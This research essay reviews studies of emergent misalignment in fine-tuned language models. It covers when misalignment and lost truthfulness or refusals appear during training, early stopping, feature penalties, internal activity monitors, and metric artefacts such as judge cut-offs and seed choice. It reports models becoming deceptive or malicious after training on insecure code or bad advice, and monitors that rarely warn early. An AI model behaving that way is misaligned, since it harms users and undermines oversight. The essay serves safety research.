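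By the last safe checkpoint, the models had made 93% of their progress on the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it with little loss in task performance.

The order of events is fairly consistent, but the timing varies. The last safe step ranges from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it moved from 24 to 12 when only the seed changed. Stopping at step 20 would have been early enough for the first of those runs but too late for the second. Early stopping therefore requires testing each run's checkpoints, ideally against a matching run on harmless data. The safe steps in the table are all multiples of 4, so the onset is known to within about four steps at best, which is a tenth of the run.

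OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not release intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein first tried splitting the data and training GPT-4o on one piece after another. Small pieces produced no measurable change, while large ones took the model past the transition. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o again at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, a 76.5% reduction, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

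This fits the idea that a model trained at a lower rate is at an earlier point on the same path, where it has learned the task but is not yet very misaligned. But the experiment gives only two points on the curve, and misalignment that rises steadily with the learning rate could fit both, so it doesn't show a threshold in GPT-4o. It does show that a model needs much less training to learn the task than to become misaligned, which is the more useful finding for someone fine-tuning a model.

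### Learning the task first, or everything together

Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked truthfulness using TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Training on insecure code made the models significantly less truthful in 13 runs, compared with 7 for the alignment gap. In 11 of the 13, the models had made an average of 99% of their task progress by the last safe checkpoint. The researchers call this pattern "Solve-Then-Generalize" because the model masters the narrow task before further updates affect related behavior.

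The two remaining runs followed a pattern that Schreiber and Goldstein call "Generalize-First". DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed had its last safe checkpoint at step 3, when it had learned only 5.9% of the task. After that, its truthfulness and the security of its code fell together, with a correlation of 0.89. In Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed, truthfulness began to fall after step 12, when the model had made no measurable progress on the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that such a model learns something general, such as "be deceptive", and that insecure code is one result. If so, no checkpoint can perform the task without also being less truthful.

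They describe the two patterns as ends of a spectrum and leave open what determines which one a model follows. Their results suggest that chance plays a large part. The two models that generalized first with one seed did the opposite with the other. With that other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed truthful through step 20, when it had fully learned the task, and Llama-3.1-70B stayed truthful through step 32, when it had learned 93.2% of it. Each model's two runs used the same data and settings, so the model, data and settings alone can't determine the pattern.

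When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, including the ones that insecure code had not affected. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint, and the other models had their last one between steps 1 and 4. No model kept 90% of its learning at a safe checkpoint. Rao and colleagues also saw misalignment jump soon after they began training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, so early onset may be common for harmful advice in general.

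Schreiber and Goldstein report that average progress at the last safe checkpoint was 38.6% for medical advice and 93% for code. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how far the training loss had fallen and the second measures how insecure the model's code had become. Step numbers are a fairer comparison, and by that measure too, the last safe checkpoint came earlier for medical advice than for code.

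Part of the difference may come from the test. Several of the 240 sentences concern human safety and harm, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice may score badly on them by doing what it was trained to do. TruthfulQA is further from the medical task, and the effect was less common there and usually came later. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and six of those had a safe checkpoint, which came after an average of 88.1% of the fall in loss. So two behaviors can start to change at different points in the same run.

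### Whether the unaffected models are immune

Schreiber and Goldstein say that emergent misalignment is "far from universal", and they suggest that a model needs a minimum size, perhaps 200 billion parameters, before fine-tuning on insecure code reliably causes it. But they trained each model for one epoch at one learning rate. If the response has a threshold, a model that stayed aligned for 43 steps may not have reached it.

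The table of safe checkpoints makes this a serious possibility. Three of the seven affected runs were still safe at step 28 or later. A study that stopped at step 24 would probably have found consistent emergent misalignment only in DeepSeek-V3.1, and would have classified Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as unaffected. A gap close to zero at the end of the run is little reassurance, because DeepSeek-V3.1 also had one at step 8.

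Other experiments show that small models can become misaligned:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no effect from insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. In *BLOCK-EM*, the same model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after one epoch of bad financial advice.
- Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and checked them every 10 steps. They labeled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. Every model crossed that line on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice.
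- On insecure code, their Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4%, but Mistral 7B did cross the line.
- Betley and colleagues' original findings included Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as a press summary from Nature Asia notes.

The Mistral result is the most direct evidence against a minimum of 200 billion parameters, because it comes from a small model trained on insecure code. But the contradiction isn't clean, because Nghiem and colleagues used two epochs of 1,000 examples, a different set of questions, and a learning rate chosen for each model and data set. They also didn't subtract the effect of training on secure code, so some of the misalignment they measured could come from the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes.

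Across the 13 models, larger ones had larger gaps after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67. One possible reason is that larger models reach the threshold sooner, so more of them had passed it by step 43. But the correlation was stronger for medical advice, at 0.90, where every model had passed its threshold within the first few steps. Size therefore probably affects how misaligned a model becomes as well as when. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the correlation for code may be due to the two largest effects, and that size is hard to separate from model family with so few models.

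The experiment supports the narrower claim that most of these open models did not become emergently misaligned from this insecure code within 43 steps at the learning rates chosen for them. Extending both the insecure and secure runs to several epochs, at more than one learning rate, would test whether they ever do.

### Why the broader change might come later

DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly all of the coding task before showing any general misalignment. This is puzzling if general misalignment is the easier solution to learn, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) suggests. A model can fit harmful training data by becoming misaligned in general or by misbehaving only on the kind of question in the data. The paper found that the general solution reached a lower training loss, held up better under small disturbances, and was more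 influential on pretraining text. The researchers got models to learn the narrow solution by adding a KL divergence term to the training loss.

Some of the conflict may come from differences in the data. Soligo and colleagues introduced data sets that cause misalignment more consistently than earlier ones. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment began quickly when the data had a strong effect, as medical advice did. If so, the results left to explain are mostly those for insecure code.

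A better solution can also take longer to find. Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of task progress stops rising when the model's code is about as insecure as it will get, but the training loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident in the same kinds of answers. If the general solution has the lower loss, continuing to reduce the loss would push the model toward it. Zhang and colleagues found a roughly logarithmic relationship between loss and alignment, which fits this explanation because it allows small reductions in loss late in training to bring large changes in behavior. The explanation is still a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring the loss of both solutions at each checkpoint.

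A model at its last safe checkpoint may already have changed in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by giving DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, such as an instruction to be evil. In this test, they counted a completion as misaligned if it scored 3 or less.

With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the version trained to the end on insecure code. Stopping early had prevented most of the change. In Qwen3-235B, most of the change was already present in the early-stopped version, even though its ordinary completions looked safe. With the three most effective prompts, that version gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the secure version and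 52% to 53% for the fully trained one. The underlying change in Qwen3-235B therefore began before the threshold, which marks the point where the misalignment becomes visible without these prompts.

### Misalignment that returns when training continues

*BLOCK-EM* describes an attempt to stop a model from learning the general solution, but one epoch of training was too short to reveal the method's weakness. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that differed between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it became misaligned. They kept 20 that made the original model misaligned when pushed in one direction and repaired the misaligned model when pushed in the opposite direction.

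During a new fine-tuning run, a penalty discourages those features from moving toward misalignment:

total loss = training loss + λ · average of [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

Here z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, and z₀ is its strength in the original model. The first sum covers features that strengthen with misalignment, and the second covers features that weaken. If a feature in the first group rises from 1.0 to 1.5, it adds 0.25 to the sum, but if it falls from 1.0 to 0.5, it adds nothing. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

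After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, the model without the penalty gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. With the penalty weight λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21%. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of data. Across six data sets, a λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average and only slightly weakened the behavior the training was meant to teach.

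With more epochs, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties, so this is not in itself a threshold response. With λ at 3,000, the model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after two epochs, compared with 21% after one epoch with a penalty a third as strong. The comparison is approximate because the longer runs used a different learning rate schedule. Still, results after one epoch appear to be a poor guide to behavior after two, which is also a weakness of the claim that most open models are immune.

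The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had remained blocked. Several tests suggest that misalignment returned in other ways within the part of the network that the penalty was meant to control. The penalty acted on layer 20 of 32, and misalignment returned even when the researchers froze all the later layers. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activity with the original model's at each generated token. A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment about 60% as strongly as the original 20. Blocking a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower at every stage but did not prevent its return.

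This supports the idea that the training process tends toward general misalignment, since the model continued to become more misaligned after the researchers had blocked the most direct way for that to happen.

### The order in which traits appear

If other changes come before misalignment, they could serve as a warning. In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such a warning by saving a checkpoint every two steps, much more often than most experiments do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up claims) and for "evil" (an active wish to harm or manipulate).

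On the misaligned medical data, the hallucination score rose sharply from step 2. The evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, about 3% to 4% of the way through training, and by step 20 it was 31 for the mild data and 47 for the strong data. Both scores stayed near zero on the clean data. On the misaligned mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 1, so more hallucination does not reliably lead to a higher evil score.

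Park and colleagues propose that hallucination comes first because it is easier to learn. A pretrained model has already seen many false claims, and alignment training only suppresses its habit of repeating them, whereas becoming malicious requires reversing something that safety training taught more thoroughly. A simpler explanation for the medical runs is that the training data consists of wrong medical answers, so inventing facts is close to the task itself. This may be another case of a model learning the task before generalizing from it, here over a span of a dozen steps. With only eight checkpoints per run, the two changes would have appeared simultaneous.

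The length of the warning is unclear. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives it as 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets at step 2 and steps 14 to 16 are only 6 or 7 checkpoints apart. The study had one run for each version of the data, and changing only the seed moved the onset by 12 steps in Qwen3-235B, so neither figure is reliable for other runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results do not show the same order. They argue that behaviors closer in meaning to the training task degrade first, and that truthfulness is closer to writing insecure code than general alignment is. As evidence, they note that truthfulness fell in more runs and tracked task progress more closely. But in the five runs where both measures fell, the last safe checkpoint for truthfulness came first only once:

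| Model | Seed | Last safe step, alignment | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 3 |

*Insecure-code runs in which both measures fell, from Schreiber and Goldstein.*

One test may detect smaller changes than the other, so these steps only roughly show which trait changed first. Still, waiting for TruthfulQA scores to fall before stopping training would have been too late in at least three of the five runs.

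Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor that warns of misalignment using the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It tracks how far the model has moved along seven directions related to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor recognized misaligned checkpoints very accurately but gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the change in behavior 16 times, earlier 4 times and later 4 times. It is therefore a low-compute way to choose which checkpoints to test properly, but it would rarely have allowed anyone to stop training before the misalignment appeared.

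### Refusals lost within the first 100 examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's refusals very early in training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Alpaca data and measured how many harmful requests it then answered unsafely. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
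|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

*Share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from Guo and colleagues. "Full" means full fine-tuning.*

With full fine-tuning, 100 examples did about as much damage as 5,000. This was also true of a version aligned with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues say this resembles a phase transition.

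The response had leveled off by 100 examples, but the data doesn't show whether the change was sudden. The smallest dose tested was 100 examples, which the model went through five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps. The refusals could have collapsed between steps 3 and 5 or declined steadily over all 25. Testing 10, 20 and 50 examples, or saving checkpoints within those 25 steps, would help locate the change. The result at 5,000 examples is also hard to interpret, because the model had lost much more than its refusals by then. The released model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, had dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, when guessing would give 25%.

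Guo and colleagues offer a reason why so little training might be enough. They compared how strongly the model favored words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance had become stronger and exceeded it at the output. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the first word of the answer recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the relative strength of the two signals without erasing the model's recognition of harmful requests. Repairing the damage was just as quick, since 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%.

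Refusals declined much more slowly with LoRA. The released model refused slightly more often after 100 examples than before fine-tuning, and most of the damage came between 100 and 5,000 examples. Nghiem and colleagues saw a similar difference in their internal measurements, which kept changing for about 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within 10 steps with full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods, so LoRA itself may not account for all of the delay. They also tested 500 and 1,000 examples, and with LoRA the rate of unsafe answers rose gradually as the amount of data grew.

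## Whether a sudden change is real or an effect of measurement

When misalignment stays near zero for much of a training run and then rises sharply, researchers draw three conclusions. One is that the curve is steep, with most of the change happening in a short stretch of training. Another is that the curve is discontinuous, with the behavior jumping from one level to another without intermediate values. The third is that the model's internal computation has reorganized and now produces answers in a new way. "Phase transition" can mean any of these, and each requires separate evidence.

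To show that a curve is steep, a researcher needs several checkpoints during the rise, enough sampled answers at each one, and a metric that doesn't exaggerate the change.

A strict discontinuity is nearly impossible because a model's answer probabilities vary continuously with its weights, and each training step changes the weights only slightly. (Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because a tiny change can send a token to a different part of the network.) A researcher can test whether the rise takes more steps at a lower learning rate. If it takes 5 steps at one rate and about 50 at a tenth of that rate, the curve is steep but continuous. Separate runs that always ended with either a high or a low level of the behavior, and never one in between, would be better evidence of a jump.

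Showing that a model has reorganized internally requires internal measurements. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether reorganization has occurred. That requires finding a simpler description of the network's workings that explains the behavior. An internal change that coincides with the behavior is weak evidence unless it recurs across runs, it is absent when the behavior is absent, and blocking or inducing it changes the behavior.

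### The argument about hard metrics

The dispute began with pretraining, when Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities" that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match jumped sharply while the underlying token probabilities improved smoothly.

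Suppose a model must get ten tokens in a row right, and its chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as the model gets larger. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the tenth power of these numbers: 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A test with 100 questions would probably show almost no correct answers at the first two sizes and what looks like a new ability at the last two, although the chance of getting each token right rose by ten percentage points each time.

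*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities might be real. It follows their call for continuous internal measures and still reports discontinuous behavior in small models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Both scores still improved suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

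This reply is weaker than it looks, because probability is a continuous but nonlinear function of log-odds. If the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise steadily from −6 to 2, its probability is 0.2% at the start, 12% halfway and 88% at the end. A steady change in log-odds therefore produces the logistic curve that is usually used to model a threshold.

The survey cites a study by Gu and colleagues that avoids this problem. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographies as model size or the share of biographies increased. The transitions remained when they measured validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Loss is based on the logarithm of probability, which does not squeeze small probabilities toward zero, so that effect cannot explain the transitions.

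So the choice of metric explains some sudden changes but not others. None of these studies concerns fine-tuning, but researchers can test for this in fine-tuning too by plotting the same checkpoints with a different measure and seeing whether the jump remains.

### What a judge's cut-off does to a curve

The usual misalignment rate, the share of answers with an alignment score below 30, is a hard metric too. Suppose the scores at each checkpoint follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average falls by 10 points every 100 steps. The share of answers below a cut-off c is then

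rate = Φ((c − μ)/σ)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Step | Average score | Share below 30 | Share below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 60 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 300 | 50 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 400 | 40 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 500 | 30 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 600 | 20 | 84.1% | 99.9% |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

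With the usual cut-off, the model seems unaffected for half the run and then deteriorates quickly. But its average score has already dropped 30 points by step 300. With a cut-off of 50, the deterioration appears 200 steps earlier in the same answers.

A simple check is to plot the rate at several cut-offs. If the point in the run where the rate starts rising shifts with the cut-off, the scores are changing gradually. If the rates at all the cut-offs rise together, the scores changed quickly.

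A cut-off is a good explanation for a long flat start but a poor one for a very steep rise. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.56σ/v steps, where σ is the standard deviation and v is the number of points the average falls per step. Here that is 256 steps, or 43% of the run. To fit the rise into a tenth of the run, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.3 points, and answers to open-ended questions are unlikely to be so uniform.

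The scores may also not follow a bell curve. If a model gives either ordinary answers that score about 90 or villainous ones that score about 10, the average score and the rate below 30 both depend only on the proportion of villainous answers. The two curves then have the same shape, and the cut-off does not distort the result. Histograms of the scores at a few checkpoints would show which case applies.

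Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so a cut-off cannot explain the steep onset they saw in DeepSeek-V3.1. They also tried defining misalignment by the proportion of bad completions, and the same models counted as misaligned.

Real judges don't use the whole scale. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the judge's alignment scores fell on only about ten values, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge wrote one particular number. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored a fixed set of answers from a model trained on a legal data set. The misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned.

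About 15% of the answers therefore scored exactly 30. If the judge gave all of them 25 at the next checkpoint, the average score would fall by less than one point, but the share of answers scoring below 30 would rise by about 15 percentage points.

Averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigns to each score removes this problem. Gupta and colleagues then got 32.71% under either rule. But these probabilities aren't available for every judge model. Gupta and colleagues could not get them from GPT-5 mini, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) excluded several newer OpenAI models as judges for similar reasons. Changing the judge can also change the measured rate. On answers from a model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. A curve that combines checkpoints scored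 by different judges could therefore show a jump where the model had barely changed.

Some papers test other cut-offs. Domingues and colleagues tested whether the ranking of their eight models depended on the cut-offs by combining three for coherence with five for misalignment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as keeping research data, and tested whether they gave it where it was harmful, such as with private user data. Moving the cut-off on their judge's misalignment score, where higher was worse, from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but fine-tuning still made the models more misaligned.

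Both checks compare finished models, which is much easier than establishing the shape of a curve. The checkpoints in the table above rank in the same order under both cut-offs, but the problem starts 200 steps later under one cut-off than under the other.

### Checkpoints, significance tests and seeds

Wide checkpoint spacing can also make a change seem sudden. If a behavior climbs steadily between checkpoints at steps 200 and 300, the climb can look instant, but the two measurements establish only that it took at most 100 steps.

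A second problem arises when researchers define the onset by statistical significance. Suppose the gap between a harmfully trained model and its control grows by a steady 0.05 points per step on a 10-point scale. Each model completes 720 sentences, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the completions are independent. The standard error of the gap is

2.5 × √(2/720) ≈ 0.13

and the gap becomes significant at about 0.26 points, which it reaches around step 5. With only 24 completions per model, it would need to reach about 1.4 points, which happens around step 28. The model is the same in both cases and has no threshold at all. The "onset" is the point at which the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the gap.

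Schreiber and Goldstein have this problem because they define the last safe checkpoint as the latest one without a significant gap. Noise strongly affected which gaps in their final results were significant. Llama-3.1-70B finished one run with a gap of 0.99 points, which was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base finished one with a gap of 1.00, which was. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 that was not significant either. Any of these models could have been drifting for some time before the test detected it.

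Working back from the end of the run, as they did, protects against false alarms. A researcher who instead took the first significant result among eight checkpoints would have up to a 34% chance of finding an onset in a model that never changed, assuming independent tests at the 5% level. But working backward has its own bias, because one missed effect late in the run makes the onset appear later than it was.

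This weakens their finding that models had made 93% of their progress on the coding task before misalignment appeared. If the gap opened gradually, it began before the last safe checkpoint, when the model had learned less of the task. The objection is weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap itself stayed near zero and then widened steeply. Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints and reporting its midpoint and width, with uncertainties, would avoid most of the problem.

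Choosing which seed to plot can be just as misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of different sizes and tested them on problems longer than those in their training data. Performance rose smoothly with size or jumped, depending on the seed, and examples of both were easy to find. This happened because runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. A curve looks smooth while successive models come from the same cluster and jumps when the next model comes from the other. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the clusters persist under smoother metrics.

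The same thing could happen in a plot of misalignment against learning rate, where each point is a separate run. A jump between two learning rates might come only from the runs having different random seeds.

Averaging over seeds can cause the opposite error, making a sudden change look gradual. If ten runs each go from 0% to 40% misaligned in a single step, the first at step 110 and the others at 20-step intervals after it, the average rises 4 points at a time until step 290. Halfway up, the average is 20%, a rate that no individual run ever had. Plotting each run separately avoids this problem. Aligning the runs at their largest increases before averaging is unreliable, because even pure noise has a largest increase and the aligned average would show a jump there.

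### A failed search for an internal transition

Rao and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment comes with a recognizable change inside the model. They report that earlier work by Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states while training a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Rao's group trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and others used the reverse order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps.

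They looked for a spike in the size of the gradient, and for a sharp turn in the path of the adapter's weights. For the turn, they compared the weights v at step t with those five steps before and after:

c(t) = cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎)

If the weights move in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

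Misalignment rose as soon as training on bad advice began. In the first phase, the adapter's path turned sharply around step 200, but this turn did not match the change in behavior. The later phases had no such turn at that point, and c rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient had one spike near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

Recovery looked even more sudden than the original change. Misalignment fell steeply within five steps (40 examples) of switching to good advice, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. This seemed to show that the misalignment was shallow and the recovery lasting. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they matched the lengths and repeated the experiment.

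According to the abstract, the rapid recovery then largely disappeared. The results section emphasizes that bad advice could now make the recovered model misaligned again, and a figure caption still describes a trend of realignment soon after the lengths were matched. Length therefore explains why the recovery seemed permanent, but how much it explains the speed is less clear. Unlike a judge's cut-off, the length mismatch is a flaw in the training data. The measured rate may really have dropped within five steps, but the drop was not a clean test of how good advice affects a misaligned model.

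The replication has several weaknesses:

- It covers one base model and mainly one data set, and it reports neither repeated seeds nor error bars.
- It still counts answers that score below 30, so its behavior curves are open to the objections above.
- It describes testing every 25th checkpoint, yet dates the recovery to step 5.
- As written, it compares the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 adapter.

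A search that finds no signature in the gradient or the adapter's path also leaves most of the model unexamined. Nadaf instead studied the internal activity of the same base model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The difference in activity produced a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects.

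Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. These results are much stronger evidence about mechanism than a coincidence in timing. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, which may partly explain why it didn't become misaligned.

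If fine-tuning mostly strengthens a structure that already exists, misalignment could appear quickly without any reorganization, so there might be no sharp turn for Rao and colleagues to find.

Internal change is also not specific to misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues found two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the main direction of internal drift, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The researchers could distinguish the runs by measuring all seven of their trait directions, but not by the overall distance.

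### The comparison with grokking

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) traces the discovery of grokking to Power and colleagues, who trained small models on modular arithmetic in 2022. Grokking is sudden generalization that comes long after memorization. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 97 + 50 is 34 if the count restarts at 113. A network can memorize a table of such sums without finding the rule behind them.

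The evidence of internal reorganization is stronger for grokking than for emergent misalignment. As Truong recounts, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the sudden improvement coincided with the appearance of circuits (groups of components working together) that represent the arithmetic using wave-like (Fourier) patterns. Accuracy on new sums is a hard metric, so Schaeffer's objection could apply to the curve alone. Identifying a mechanism that appears when accuracy improves answers that objection much better than a steeper curve would.

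Emergent misalignment resembles grokking in that a broader change can follow the learning of a narrow task. But a network that groks gets better at the task it was trained on, where its answers can be checked against a known rule. Emergent misalignment changes a model's behavior on unrelated questions, and some of these, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, have no single correct answer. The delay is also much shorter than in grokking. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap opened almost as soon as the model had learned to write insecure code. Grokking does not yet explain emergent misalignment, but it is a useful analogy and a source of experiments.

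### Measures that can move before the answers do

Sampling is a poor way to detect rare behavior. Suppose the chance of a misaligned answer is 0.01% at one checkpoint, 0.1% at the next and 1% at the third. A researcher who samples 400 answers at each checkpoint should expect 0.04, 0.4 and 4 misaligned ones. The measured rate would probably be zero at the first two checkpoints, even though the natural logarithm of the probability rose by about 2.3 at each step.

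To see such early changes, researchers can write down an answer in advance and compute how probable the model finds it. No sampling or judging is necessary after that. Nadaf used pairs of answers of similar length, one misaligned (a⁺) and one aligned (a⁻), to questions unrelated to the training data:

M = average of [ log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q) ]

A rise in M can mean that the model has shifted toward the misaligned answers, or only that the aligned ones have become less probable, for instance because the model's style has changed. The two terms are therefore worth tracking separately.

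Nadaf calculated how the first training step affected this margin for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. Insecure code pushed the margin further toward misalignment in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, though the average difference was only about 7% of the push shared by the two data sets. The first-step calculation also predicted which prompts would move most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was about the same at step 20 as at step 375.

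Sampled answers did not show this difference, and if anything the order was the reverse of what was expected. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

Ordinary harmless chat data pushed the margin in the same direction as insecure code, so the margin's rise at step 1 does not show misalignment. The gradient from the harmless data even aligned with the margin slightly more closely than the gradient from insecure code did. Training on the teaching version also raised the margin. An early rise therefore needs to be compared with a run on harmless data, just as a misalignment rate does.

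A shift in preference between fixed answers also doesn't translate directly into a rate. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured both in three models fine-tuned on bad advice:

| Training data | Misaligned sampled answers | Preference shift, 50 main pairs | Preference shift, 10 validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 0.448 | 0.290 |
| Financial | 34.5% | 0.470 | 0.296 |
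| Sports | 27.3% | 0.412 | 0.290 |

*Results from* *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* *A positive shift means that fine-tuning favored the misaligned answer.*

The three shifts are almost identical on the validation pairs, although the model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers noticeably more often than the other two. The medical model wrote the fixed answers, so they may also represent its kind of misalignment better than that of the other models. To find when a change starts, a researcher could compute the fixed-answer measure at every checkpoint and also sample answers at some of them, because only sampled answers show how often a user would encounter the behavior.

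## Effects that rise and then fade as training continues

A cut-off on a judge's scores can make a gradual rise look sudden, but it can't turn a steady rise into a fall, because the share of answers below any fixed score keeps growing as long as the answers keep getting worse. A rate that peaks and then falls must come from either a second process that counteracts the first or a measurement that becomes unreliable partway through training.

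Some behaviors level off rather than fade. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models gave misaligned answers 31.9% of the time on average after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. These averages come from the best runs in a search over learning rates, which would tend to exclude runs that had trained too hard. Nadaf saw a slight decline within a single epoch of training on bad advice, from 30.0% a quarter of the way through to 27.7% at the end, but the uncertainty range for the final figure is about 21% to 35%, so the rate may not have fallen.

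### When bad answers stop making sense

Heavy training can spread a behavior and break the model's output at the same time. Let c be the share of answers that are coherent, and m the share of those coherent answers that are misaligned. The rate over all answers is then

r = c × m

This rate falls whenever c shrinks by a larger factor than m grows, even if m never stops rising.

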